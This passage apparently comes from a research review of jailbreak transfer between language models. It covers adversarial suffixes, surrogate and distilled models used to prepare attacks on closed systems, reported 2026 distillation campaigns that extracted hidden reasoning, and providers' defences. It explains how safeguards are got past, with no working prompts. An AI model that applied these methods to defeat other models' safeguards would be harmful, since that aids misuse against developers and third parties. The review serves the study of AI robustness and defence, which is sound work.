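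Unlike an attacker on an image model, an attacker on a language model does not have to keep the change to the input small. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, point out that people can see any altered word, but that this doesn't matter for a jailbreak, because no rewording of a harmful request should get an answer. Language model studies therefore have no equivalent of the pixel limits that explained much of the variation between image studies. They differ more in how they decide whether an attack has worked.

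### Deciding whether a jailbreak worked

Deciding whether an attack on a language model succeeded requires judging the model's reply, whereas a classifier's label is simply right or wrong. The crudest method searches the reply for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" and counts the attack as a success if it finds none. It therefore also counts a model as jailbroken when it replies with nonsense or asks the user to clarify without using those phrases.

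Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, considered this method brittle and instead used Llama Guard, an open model that labels replies as harmful or harmless. Llama Guard doesn't check whether a harmful reply is relevant to the request. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, used a judge that does, from StrongREJECT, a public collection of jailbreaks. This judge scores each reply from 0 (safe or irrelevant) to 1 (harmful and fully helpful). They found that weaker judges greatly overestimated transfer because they often counted replies as successes that were not refusals but contained nothing harmful.

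Counting every non-refusal as a successful attack exaggerates the harm most for weaker models. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's Claude models on five benchmarks under 28 jailbreaks. The least capable model, Haiku 4.5, lost an average of 33.1% of its performance, while Opus 4.6 at its highest thinking effort lost only 7.7%. A strong model that stops refusing probably answers almost as well as it normally does.

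The number of replies per prompt also matters. Angell's group drew ten and defined two measures:

$$\mu(\tilde p, M) = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10} J(p, r_j), \qquad \delta(\tilde p, M) = \max_{j} J(p, r_j).$$

Here $p$ is the harmful request, $\tilde p$ is its jailbroken version, $r_1, \dots, r_{10}$ are the replies of model $M$ to $\tilde p$, and $J$ is the judge's score. The jailbreak's strength is the average score $\mu$, and its success is the maximum score $\delta$. A prompt that gets a fully harmful answer one time in ten and a refusal otherwise has a strength of about 0.1 but a 65% chance of a success score of 1.

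For nearly one in five prompts, the lowest of the ten scores was 0 and the highest was 1. For about a quarter, the gap between lowest and highest was at least 0.75. A study that scores only one reply per prompt will therefore miss many jailbreaks that sometimes work.

### The first transfers to commercial models

Zou's group searched for suffixes, strings of text that make a model comply when added to a harmful request. They prepared them on small open chat models, Vicuna and in one case also Guanaco, and looked for suffixes that worked across many requests and several models at once. They then tried them on commercial models with 388 new requests. The table shows the percentage of requests on which the attack succeeded:

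| Suffix | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Better of two prepared on Vicuna | 34.3 | 34.5 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 31.7 |
| One prepared on Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4 | 29.1 | 37.6 | 1.8 | 36.1 |
| Any of four suffixes | 86.6 | 46.9 | 47.9 | 2.1 | 66.0 |

The paper's best-known numbers are in the last row, which counts a request as a success if any one of four suffixes worked. Google's PaLM 2 also generated eight replies per prompt, while the other models generated one, so each request to it had up to 32 chances to succeed. A single suffix succeeded on a third to a half of requests to the two GPT models and almost never on Claude 2. Still, suffixes developed on models that anyone could download got past the safeguards of commercial systems whose weights the attackers could not access.

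Zou and colleagues suspected that the GPT models were easier targets because Vicuna had been trained on ChatGPT's answers, making it a partial copy of ChatGPT. The table only weakly supports this. If Vicuna resembled GPT-3.5 in particular, suffixes prepared on Vicuna alone should have worked better on GPT-3.5 than on GPT-4, but the two rates are almost the same. They are also close to PaLM 2's, although PaLM 2's extra replies inflate its rate. The group proposed a better test, in which open models would be trained on answers from Claude or GPT-4 to see whether attacks on the model that supplied the answers improve.

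The suffixes also overfit to the surrogates, as happens in image attacks. As the search went on, they transferred better to closed models at first and then worse, even though they kept improving on the surrogates.

When attacks later fail on the same commercial models, the failures are hard to interpret. Zou's group warned the companies before publishing and expected its examples to stop working. Meade and colleagues mostly left closed models out of their analysis for this reason. An outsider can't tell whether the owner has patched a model against a known attack, or which filters and hidden instructions the owner has added.

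### Two kinds of failure

Meade's group repeated the attack on 13 open models. It measured how much adding a suffix to the requests raised the share of harmful replies, counting any fall as zero. Suffixes prepared on Vicuna and Guanaco transferred to some models, such as MPT-7B, but the average rise was zero for Gemma 7B, Llama 2 7B and one version of Starling 7B. Developers had used preferences between replies to train these three models for safety. The group reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but found little transfer to GPT-4.

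Using the hardened models as surrogates didn't help. Suffixes prepared on the 7B version of Llama 2 failed on the 13B version, and vice versa. But many of these suffixes had failed on the surrogate too. Those prepared on Llama 2 13B raised that model's rate of harmful replies by only 4 percentage points on average, and two of the three prepared on both Llamas together got no harmful reply from either. An attack that fails on the surrogate has nothing to transfer, so these results are stronger evidence that the search was weak than that the models differ. Tan and colleagues provide better evidence that the two Llamas differ. Their attack worked on descendants of the 7B model but almost never on those of the 13B model.

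Meade's group also copied the chat version of Llama 2 7B by fine-tuning the base version on the chat version's answers. On five sets of unsafe requests, the copy gave harmful replies 0.2% of the time and the original never did, so the copy had learned which requests to refuse. But an attack search broke the copy within its first few steps, while the original was slow and hard to break. Many jailbreaks that work on such a copy will fail on the model it imitates.

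*Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024) tested transfer between models that take a picture along with text. An attacker can adjust a picture's pixels smoothly, which avoids the difficulty of searching over discrete tokens. Using more than 40 open models, the researchers prepared images meant to make a model answer harmful requests. The images always worked on the model they were made for, so weak attacks can't explain why they had little or no effect on any other model, even one with the same image component or the same language model. Images prepared on eight models at once worked on all eight but failed on every model outside the group.

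The exceptions were nearly identical models. Schaeffer's group had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how harmful and helpful the replies were, and the attacked model's ratings reached about 87.5%.

| How the target differed from the surrogate | Rating of the target's replies |
|---|---|
| Same starting weights, extra training data | Rose from about 15% to 40–60% |
| Same model after three times as much training | About 40%, against about 30% without an attack |
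| Same starting weights, trained in two stages instead of one | No transfer |

When the surrogates were eight close relatives of the target, attacks transferred almost completely, except to the model trained in two stages. This fits how gradients combine, since adding surrogates strengthens only what they share with the target. Eight unrelated models evidently shared almost nothing useful with a ninth. Attackers rarely have eight near-copies of a commercial model, but if a company built its model by fine-tuning a public one, they can start from that public model. Schaeffer and colleagues claim only that they failed to find transferable image jailbreaks despite serious effort.

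### Results on newer closed models

The models targeted in these studies are now several generations old, but some researchers still test them. *TAO-Attack* (2026) reports that a suffix prepared on a 7-billion-parameter Vicuna succeeded on 82% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo, but that success rates were low on GPT-4 Turbo and two Gemini Flash models. GPT-3.5 has been the easy target since 2023, so a high success rate against it is weak evidence of how well an attack works on other models.

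Newer text attacks do transfer to newer models. *JailBound* (2026) prepared attacks on Qwen 2.5 14B, an open model, and found these transfer rates:

| Target | Transfer rate |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 47.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39.2% |
| GPT-4o | 36.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 32.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 29.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17.5% |

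In 2023, Zou's group noticed that attacks succeeded less often against newer models. In these results, the developer matters more than the release date. Gemini 3 Pro resisted the attack less well than Gemini 2.5 Pro, and GPT-5.1 resisted it slightly less well than GPT-4.1. Each rate is the average for two versions of the attack. The version optimized more strongly against the surrogate transferred less well to every target, and overfitting to the surrogate may again be the reason.

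*ContextualJailbreak* (2026) used a stricter selection. It took 40 attacks that had received the highest harm score on gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and replayed them unchanged on closed models. The average success rates on its two Claude targets were 16.2% and 6.2%, well below those on the GPT and Gemini targets. All 40 attacks had worked on the surrogate, so the low rates can't be due to attacks that failed there. The two studies' attacks, requests and judges differ too much to compare their figures directly, but both found that attacks transferred least well to Claude models, as Zou's group had found with Claude 2.

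Image jailbreaks still transfer poorly to closed models. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested images prepared on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. GPT-5 complied with 24% of the requests without an attack and 26% with one. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate fell from 30% to 20%. These comparisons suggest that almost none of the images transferred, although the rates with the attack alone would imply that roughly one in four or five had. The paper attributes the poor transfer to the difference in size between the surrogate and the targets, and leaves larger surrogates for later work.

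Altered pictures succeed much more often when the aim is only to make a model describe a picture wrongly:

- *DarkLLM* (2026) includes results for an earlier method that tries to make the model describe something the attacker chose. It succeeded 65% of the time on GPT-4o, 42% on Gemini 3 Flash and 34% on GPT-5 mini.
- *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) asked models whether an altered picture and caption matched. On 1,000 pairs, one established attack succeeded about 69% of the time on two small GPT-4.1 models, 47% on GPT-5 Mini and 33% on GPT-5 Nano.
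- *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* (2026) reports about 67% on both Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o. It counts a description as wrong when its similarity to a reference falls below a threshold, and averages over many thresholds because there is no natural place to draw the line.

*Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) covers the newest targets and shows GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 all describing an altered picture of a panda as a dog. These are selected examples, which prove that such failures happen but don't show how often.

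The gap between misdescription and jailbreaks may exist because models resemble one another more in how they process pictures than in how they decide to refuse. Attacks on image classifiers exploit patterns that many models learn from similar photographs, so if one model's image component identifies a picture as a dog, another's may too. Refusals, however, depend on safety training, which each company does differently. No study here tested both kinds of attack on the same pictures and models, so this explanation is a guess.

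### Predicting which jailbreaks transfer

Angell's group tried to predict transfer as well as count it. They took 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, and applied 33 known jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests. Each model answered each of the resulting 10,329 prompts ten times, which gave about two million judged replies. The 20 models form 380 ordered pairs of a source, which serves as the surrogate, and a target.

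They measured similarity by comparing each prompt's 100 nearest neighbours in the two models, using 10,000 harmless prompts so that the models' handling of dangerous requests would not affect the score. Their version divides the number of neighbours on both lists by the number on either list. If the lists share 59 of their 100 neighbours, for example, the score is 59/141, or about 0.42.

For each pair, the group tested whether a jailbreak's strength on the source predicted its success on the target, counting $\delta \ge 0.5$ as a success. They used the AUROC, which is the chance that a random prompt that succeeded on the target was stronger on the source than a random prompt that failed. Guessing would give 0.5. Suppose four prompts have strengths of 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1 on the source, and the first and third succeed on the target. Of the four possible pairs of a success and a failure, the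 success is stronger in all but one (0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 0.75.

A jailbreak's strength on the source model predicted its success on the target model better when the two models were more similar. In this sample, no pair with high similarity had a low AUROC. Pairs with low similarity varied widely, and source strength was still a good predictor for some of them.

The relationship between similarity and transfer was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters, which Angell and colleagues take as a sign that it grows stronger with scale. But only six of the 20 models are that large, which gives just 15 pairs. Three of the six are 70-billion-parameter Llamas. Models from one developer tend to share training data, safety training and representations, and any of these could make the same jailbreak work on several of them. The group also measured similarity at the layer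 that best predicted transfer, which makes the relationship look somewhat stronger than it would at a layer chosen in advance.

The AUROC measures how well the source ranks the prompts, not how many succeed, so a target on which only ten of the 10,329 prompts work could still have an AUROC near 1. The calculation also pools all 33 strategies, so some of the predictive power may come from certain strategies being weak on every model and others being strong on every model. Calculating the AUROC within each strategy would show how much is left for similarity to explain.

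The group also averaged transfer in both directions between each pair of models, because its similarity measure is symmetric. But transfer can be stronger in one direction than the other. In *ContextualJailbreak*'s tests on open models, the largest model was much less vulnerable to attacks found on the others. A symmetric measure cannot predict this difference, so an attacker or a defender would also need to know how robust the target is.

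Similarity on harmless prompts may also fail to predict transfer when someone has deliberately changed how a model responds to attacks. *Snare* (2026) reports near-zero transfer of suffixes in either direction between open models and lightly adapted versions of them, apparently because the adaptation is a defence. In tests by Tan's group, attacks transferred much more between models and versions that had undergone ordinary fine-tuning.

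### Training a surrogate on harmless answers

A correlation between similarity and transfer leaves open whether making two models more alike would make more jailbreaks transfer. Angell's group tried to find out by distillation. They trained a student from one family on the answers of a teacher from another, and used the teacher as the target:

| Teacher (target) | Student (surrogate) |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
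| Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.2 3B |
| Gemma 2 27B | Qwen 2.5 14B |

The teacher models answered 52,000 instructions, all of them harmless. The researchers added refusals generated by the student model to the training data, because fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards. An attacker who copied a commercial model this way would not send it anything that looked like an attack.

In the Gemma pair, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42, and in the other two it rose by 0.10 to 0.12. Most of the rise came early in training. To measure transfer, the group took the jailbreaks with a strength of at least $\tau$ on the student and averaged their success on the teacher:

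$$T(\tau) = \frac{1}{|A_\tau|}\sum_{\tilde p \in A_\tau} \delta(\tilde p, \text{teacher}), \qquad A_\tau = \{\tilde p : \mu(\tilde p, \text{student}) \ge \tau\}.$$

This average rose in all three pairs, at every threshold the group tried from 0.5 to 0.9. It rose for the 10,329 existing prompts and for new attacks that the group prepared on each student before and after training.

Learning how a target answers ordinary questions made the student a better model for preparing attacks, even though it had seen no examples of what the target refuses. Angell and colleagues conclude that greater similarity causes more transfer. The experiment shows that the training procedure improved transfer in these three pairs, but it doesn't establish that resemblance to the particular target was the reason.

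The existing prompts show the difficulty. Training the student doesn't change the teacher, so each prompt's success on the teacher stays the same throughout. The average can rise only because different prompts now count as strong on the student. Here is a made-up example with $\tau = 0.5$:

| Prompt | Success on teacher | Strength on student before | Strength on student after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
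| B | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.4 |

Before training, all four prompts count and $T$ is 0.5. Afterwards, only A and B count and $T$ is 0.85. The student may now resist the same prompts as the teacher, which would make it a better surrogate for this teacher. Or it may have become harder to jailbreak in general, so that only prompts that work on almost any model still pass the threshold. In that case, $T$ would rise for unrelated targets too.

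The new attacks are better evidence because the prompts change and the teacher must respond to the new ones. But training on a large set of clean answers might make a student a better surrogate in general, just as smoother image classifiers were better surrogates.

A control with an unrelated teacher would separate these explanations. The group could train the same Qwen student on Llama's answers and test its jailbreaks on Gemma. If transfer to Gemma rose as much as it did after training on Gemma's own answers, the choice of teacher would not matter. Testing each existing student on the other two teachers would be an easier first step, since it needs no new training. The paper reports neither test. Its only control is distillation from a larger Llama to a smaller one, which barely changed their similarity. The paper suggests that related models are already about as close as their capacity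 allows. This control shows that distillation doesn't always raise similarity, but not whether a gain in transfer depends on the teacher.

Other details also leave the cause uncertain. The transfer curves did not closely match the similarity curves, which Angell and colleagues attribute to measuring similarity at a single layer. They also trained each of the three pairs only once, with one set of training choices, so it is unknown how much the gains would vary between runs.

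This result and Meade's can both be true, though they also seem to conflict. Meade's copy of Llama 2 refused like the original but was far easier to jailbreak. Many jailbreaks found on a student may fail on its teacher, even if more of them work than before the student was trained, so better transfer doesn't mean that the student faithfully copies the teacher's safeguards. The measures also differ, since Angell's takes the worst of ten replies from the target, while Meade's group looked at one reply per prompt.

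Every target in the study was open-weight. The training step needs only the target's answers, so an attacker could try it on a closed model, but couldn't measure whether the student's representations had moved closer to the target's. A commercial service may also screen requests and replies with separate classifiers, which Angell and colleagues recommend because safeguards trained into the weights remain exposed to this kind of attack. *Targeting Alignment* (Noirot Ferrand, Beugin and colleagues, 2025) treats the decision to refuse as a classifier embedded in the model and approximates it with part of the model's own layers. This requires the target's weights, so it doesn't show that anyone can approximate a closed model this way. The closest thing to a test of distillation on closed targets is still the success of Vicuna's suffixes against the GPT models in 2023, and that comparison also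 had no control.

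## Copying of closed models observed in 2026

Angell's group trained each of its student models on answers to 52,000 instructions. In February 2026 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, said that three Chinese companies had collected about 300 times as many exchanges with Claude, more than 16 million, to improve their own models.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) names the companies as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and it says the three got in through resellers and about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It gives a count for each company and its reasons for naming it:

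| Company | Exchanges | What it wanted from Claude | Basis for the attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, rewording of politically sensitive questions | Account data that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, tool use, computer use, image understanding | Account data that matched senior employees' public profiles |
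| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use | Account data, infrastructure, and timing that fitted its public product plans |

Two other American developers made similar claims that month. Google described more than 100,000 prompts aimed at extracting the step-by-step reasoning of its Gemini models but did not say who was responsible, according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CNAS. OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and systematically collected its models' outputs, according to Just Security. Anthropic has also accused Alibaba, the developer of the Qwen models, of conducting 28.8 million interactions through 25,000 fraudulent accounts in six weeks, CyberScoop reports.

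On 8 September, three US security agencies backed these accusations. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI as well as the three companies Anthropic had accused. The agencies put the total at billions of tokens since at least late 2024. They also say that the Chinese government was probably aware of the copying, and that distillation is the core of these companies' strategy. They link some models to the specific models they were trained on, saying, for example, that Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on data from GPT-4o and Kimi K3 on data from Claude Fable 5.

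On 30 September, OpenAI described a smaller campaign with a different aim in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*. It says the operators manipulated its models into revealing "protected reasoning", the working that a model does before it answers and that OpenAI hides from customers. According to the Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*, the activity began on 1 July, and on 24 and 25 July OpenAI saw 16,000 requests of this kind from more than 4,000 users. OpenAI then linked over 15,000 users to similar prompts and had shut the campaign down by 28 July. It attributes a "core cluster" of the activity to people associated with Moonshot, but says it is unclear whether all the operators worked for the same party.

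At its peak, the campaign OpenAI reported made about four requests per user, while Anthropic counted nearly 700 exchanges per account. Even if all 16,000 requests had succeeded, they would have produced a thousandth as many replies as Anthropic reported. OpenAI said only that the attempts were "not necessarily successful". It did not give a success rate, name the models involved or say how many of the users had links to Moonshot, as Tom's Hardware notes in *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*.

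### What outsiders could check

Independent researchers have confirmed the weakness OpenAI described. They tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in early July and recovered hidden reasoning, and OpenAI acknowledged that their methods worked. After the companies responded to their report, the researchers could no longer repeat the attacks, according to Tom's Hardware.

Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, notes that OpenAI blamed people linked to Moonshot for using the weakness but cited no technical evidence. The company told him it was withholding further information "for security reasons". Anthropic gave more detail in February, listing the kinds of evidence it had used and saying that in some cases industry partners had seen the same actors on their own platforms. But it published none of the underlying records, so outsiders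 cannot repeat the attribution.

The US agencies' advisory gives more detail, some of it odd. It lists twelve American models that DeepSeek supposedly used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. One of them is GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, months after R1 came out. DeepSeek may have used GPT-5 for later versions of these models, but the advisory's account of DeepSeek mentions no later versions. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI publishes, so anyone can run it without going through OpenAI. These entries don't disprove the main accusation, but they suggest that the lists need checking before anyone relies on them to work out which model learned from which.

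The next day, China's commerce ministry called the accusation of "industrial-scale" distillation groundless. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports the ministry's argument that distillation is a neutral, widely used technique and that American companies have distilled Chinese models. The ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States used the accusation as a pretext to act against Chinese companies. Its statement defends distillation more than it denies that Chinese companies do it, and Xinhua's version mentions "Chinese companies' distillation practices".

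The comparison with American companies is only partly fair, because the Chinese models in question are largely open. Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, counts distillation from an open model as authorised if the licence permits it (*Issue Brief*, 2026). But Chinese companies are not the only ones accused of distilling closed models. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* reports that, according to OpenAI, Elon Musk admitted in court that his company xAI had trained models on OpenAI's outputs. CNAS would not call that adversarial distillation, because its definition covers only copying for a foreign adversary.

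The accused companies have said little. Moonshot denied in July that it had made Kimi K3 by distillation, but declined to comment on the advisory when the news agency AFP asked. AFP's report, published by CNA as *China says US accusations of AI theft are 'groundless'*, quotes no reply from the other five.

Outsiders also can't measure how much the copying helped. CNAS explains that a direct test would require training the same model twice, with and without the distilled data, and analysts have neither the data nor the hundreds of millions of dollars needed. Comparing Chinese and American models doesn't settle the question either. Chinese models come closer to American ones in science and programming than in abstract puzzles, but the companies could have produced this pattern either by copying the skills that are easiest to extract or by concentrating on the most profitable ones.

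CNAS nevertheless thinks the benefit was probably large, partly because of the volume of text. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, estimates that the 16 million exchanges came to between 150 and 400 billion tokens. CNAS says that even a share of this divided among the three companies would exceed, by orders of magnitude, the 6.4 billion tokens of worked examples on which DeepSeek reportedly fine-tuned R1. An equal split would give each company 50 to 133 billion tokens, or 8 to 21 times as many. But DeepSeek had less than 1% of the exchanges, which at the same average length per exchange is about 1.4 to 3.8 billion tokens, fewer than the R1 examples. The argument from volume therefore works for MiniMax and perhaps for Moonshot, but it would work for DeepSeek only if the other campaigns that OpenAI and the US agencies allege supplied enough additional text.

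### Copying a model and attacking it

All of these accounts describe companies copying models to build better products, which is theft rather than reconnaissance in the terms Jagielski's group used. The skills Anthropic lists are mostly commercial, such as coding and operating software. The Frontier Model Forum's list of usual targets is similar, with mathematics, programming, image understanding and general reasoning. Neither list includes the teacher's refusals, which an attacker would most want to reproduce.

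The dangers that the companies warn about also differ from a surrogate attack, in which the attacker uses the student model to find prompts that make the teacher misbehave. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* gives the example of someone who distils a model's cyber skills into a student and uses the student to break into a third party's computers, which the original model would have refused to help with.

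In an experiment, Birch's group copied ChatGPT and used the copy to develop attacks on it. The disclosures by Anthropic and OpenAI, as published and as reported in the press, describe no case of anyone doing this with a model copied in these campaigns. The US advisory is slightly less clear. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), it maps the campaigns to categories in MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI, including "AI attack staging". That category covers both training a stand-in for the target and crafting malicious inputs, so the label may refer only to the copying.

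The lack of reported cases is weak evidence that none have happened. A company can see the queries someone uses to copy its model, but not what they do with the copy. Anthropic could check the timing of MiniMax's campaign against MiniMax's public product plans, but someone preparing attacks wouldn't publish their plans. An attacker who prepares a jailbreak offline sends the target only the finished prompt, which doesn't show which surrogate it came from.

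Some of the campaigns did attack their targets in another sense, because they defeated a safeguard by getting the model to reveal reasoning that its developer hides. The operators did this by querying the target directly, so these attacks don't show whether a copy would have helped them.

### Whether copied models make better surrogates

If a company has already copied a closed model and published the resulting weights, an attacker can download them instead of making a copy. This is the basis of an argument that widespread distillation makes closed models easier to attack. Distilled student models come to resemble their teachers, companies release some of these students openly, and attacks transfer better between similar models, so attackers get closer surrogates without having to train them.

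Each step has some support, but very little of it comes from the models that the argument is about:

| Premise | Tested or documented | Not tested or not established |
|---|---|---|
| Students come to resemble their teachers | Angell's three pairs of open models, with 3 to 27 billion parameters | Students of today's leading closed models |
| Companies release some students openly | Several accused companies publish weights | Which published models learned from which closed ones |
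| Resemblance raises transfer | Angell's 20 open models and three distilled pairs; Tan's 40 fine-tuned versions of public models | Closed targets and their alleged students |

How closely a student resembles its teacher probably depends on how its developer uses the teacher. According to CNAS, the developer can collect the teacher's answers, collect its reasoning, have it clean up other training data, or have it grade the student's own attempts. Training on the teacher's answers or reasoning teaches the student to write what the teacher would write, whereas a student that only receives grades learns what the teacher grades highly but still generates its own answers, so there is less reason to expect the two to behave alike. Anthropic says that DeepSeek used Claude for both reasoning and grading, but does not say in what proportion.

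The Frontier Model Forum describes another method, which directly trains the student to resemble the teacher. The developer trains a separate model to tell the teacher's replies from the student's, then trains the student until that model can't tell them apart. This training goal would be close to ideal for an attacker who wanted a faithful surrogate, though it would apply only to the kinds of prompts used in training.

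Learning from many teachers should make a student less like any one of them. The US advisory lists twelve source models for DeepSeek and eighteen for Moonshot, from four American developers. The simple picture of gradients used earlier for several image surrogates gives a rough idea of the effect. Suppose that any two teachers' gradients have a cosine of $c$, and that the student's gradient is just the average of its $K$ teachers'. Its cosine with each teacher is then

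$$\sqrt{c + \frac{1-c}{K}}.$$

A student with one teacher has a cosine of 1 with that teacher. With twelve teachers and $c = 0.1$, the student's cosine is about 0.42 with each teacher and about 0.24 with a similar model that was not among them. Both are well above the 0.1 between two unrelated models. If real students behaved anything like this, a student of many teachers would be a mediocre copy of each but a fairly good general-purpose surrogate. However, real students are not averages of their teachers, and text attacks don't follow gradients so neatly.

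Refusals are a bigger problem for the argument. The Forum warns that distilled models can keep strong coding abilities "while having learned little, if any, of the safety training" of their teachers. Anthropic also thinks illicit copies are unlikely to keep its safeguards. Neither gives a measurement, but if they are right, many of these students are poor surrogates for studying refusals. A model that answers every harmful request needs no jailbreak, so an attacker can't use it to find out which jailbreaks work. Angell's group dealt with this by mixing the student's own refusals into the training data. A commercial student has whatever safety training its developer chose to add, and the developer may want it to refuse different things than the teacher does. Anthropic reports that DeepSeek had Claude write "censorship-safe" alternatives to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably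 to train DeepSeek's own models to avoid such topics.

The two common warnings about distillation partly conflict. A copy that loses more of its teacher's safeguards is more dangerous to use directly, but an attacker can learn less from it about how to get past those safeguards. The warnings don't strictly contradict each other, because Angell's student models became better surrogates without seeing any of their teachers' refusals. It is unknown how far that result would hold for a student with almost no safeguards.

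Outside Angell's study, research on distilled models has mostly measured what the student model can do rather than how closely it matches its teacher. CNAS cites limited measurements by the research group Epoch AI, which found that distillation improved models' scores on particular benchmarks. OpenAI describes an internal study of how much more cyber skill a student gains from its teacher's exact reasoning than from the teacher's visible outputs.

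It is easy to confirm that companies release models openly, since anyone can download the weights. CNAS notes that large American cloud services host open-weight models from DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot. It is uncertain whether these models were distilled from the closed models an attacker wants to target. The US agencies say Kimi K3 was, and Moonshot denies it. CNAS adds that other developers can freely distil from an open student model in turn. Whatever the first student learned from a closed model could then spread to models whose developers never queried the closed model, presumably weakening at each step.

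The evidence that resemblance raises transfer is also weaker for distilled models. Tan's basic attack and Schaeffer's image attacks transferred mainly between models that had started from the same weights. A student of Claude shares none of Claude's weights and resembles it only through training on text. The experimental evidence that this kind of resemblance raises transfer comes from Angell's three pairs, which had no control with an unrelated teacher.

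The advisory's claims could be used to test the argument on real systems. It says that Alibaba distilled Claude models and GPT-5 in late 2025, and it doesn't list Gemini among Alibaba's sources. Researchers could run the same attack search on open-weight Qwen models from before and after that period, then compare how well the resulting attacks transfer to Claude and to Gemini. If newer Qwen models are better surrogates in general, transfer to both should improve. A larger improvement for Claude would suggest that the alleged copying caused the extra improvement, although one developer's models would be a small sample.

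Anthropic could test for the resemblance without running any attacks. It has Claude's weights and can download the models allegedly trained on Claude's outputs, so it can compare their internal representations with Claude's, using older models from the same developers as a baseline. Anthropic reported no such comparison in its February disclosure.

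## Defences against model extraction

A company can make its model harder to copy by returning less with each answer. If it returns labels instead of scores, an attacker can no longer work out a logistic regression by solving a few equations. Rounding the scores is a milder step, and it does little for a simple model. In the earlier worked example, the interface returned probabilities of 0.622, 0.924 and 0.378. Had it rounded them to 0.6, 0.9 and 0.4, the attacker would have calculated slightly different weights:

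| | From exact scores | From scores rounded to one decimal |
|---|---|---|
| $w_1$ | 2 | 1.79 |
| $w_2$ | −1 | −0.81 |
| $\beta$ | 0.5 | 0.41 |
| Decision boundary | $x_2 = 2x_1 + 0.5$ | $x_2 = 2.21x_1 + 0.5$ |

Rounding shrinks all three parameters, but the boundary depends only on their ratios, so it hardly moves. With more queries, the attacker could average out much of the remaining error.

Returning only labels also makes a model less useful to honest customers. A bank that uses a fraud detector wants its staff to look at the most suspicious payments first, but it can't rank payments that are all labelled "fraud".

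Language model providers can withhold log-probabilities, as Anthropic does for Claude. OpenAI and Google restricted their interfaces after Carlini's group used them to recover models' last layers. Without log-probabilities, an attacker needs about 2,500 replies to the same prompt to estimate a refusal probability near one half with a standard error of one percentage point. Collecting that many replies is slow and conspicuous, but it still gives the attacker the information. Withholding log-probabilities also prevents researchers from measuring fidelity the way Chlenski's group did.

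### Hiding the reasoning

Companies hide the reasoning a language model writes before it answers, because it makes such good training data. They often still send it to the customer in encrypted form. The customer's program sends the encrypted block back with each request, so the company doesn't have to store it, as Tom's Hardware explains. OpenAI says the operators of the July campaign against it got the models to output their reasoning without breaking this encryption.

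Anthropic has since tied each block to the conversation it came from. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that editing the earlier part of a conversation was a common way to extract Claude's reasoning. The interface now returns an error if a block comes back with different instructions, tools or messages from those that produced it. On several models, only the account that created a block, or a linked account, can use it, which stops a banned distiller from moving saved transcripts to a new account. The conversation check covers all API accounts on the two newest models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. On Fable 5.1 and the 5.5 models, it covers only accounts opened since 31 August 2026, because Anthropic sees the most abuse among new accounts.

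OpenAI has taken similar steps with GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, according to *OpenAI 公布反蒸馏防护进展*, an article on the Chinese news site IT之家. If a customer changes an earlier message, the interface drops the reasoning that followed it. Older models with weaker safeguards can't read the new models' reasoning.

These checks cause trouble for honest developers. Many programs shorten a long conversation by rewriting its earlier turns, and on Claude that can now produce an error. Developers can choose to have the affected blocks dropped, but Claude then continues without its earlier reasoning and may use far more tokens, which they pay for. Anthropic offers its own tool for shortening conversations instead. Customers also get only a summary of the reasoning by default. In *The text in Claude Code's extended thinking*, McCanna warns other developers to consider this before promising anyone an audit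 trail, since a summary isn't a record of what led the model to act.

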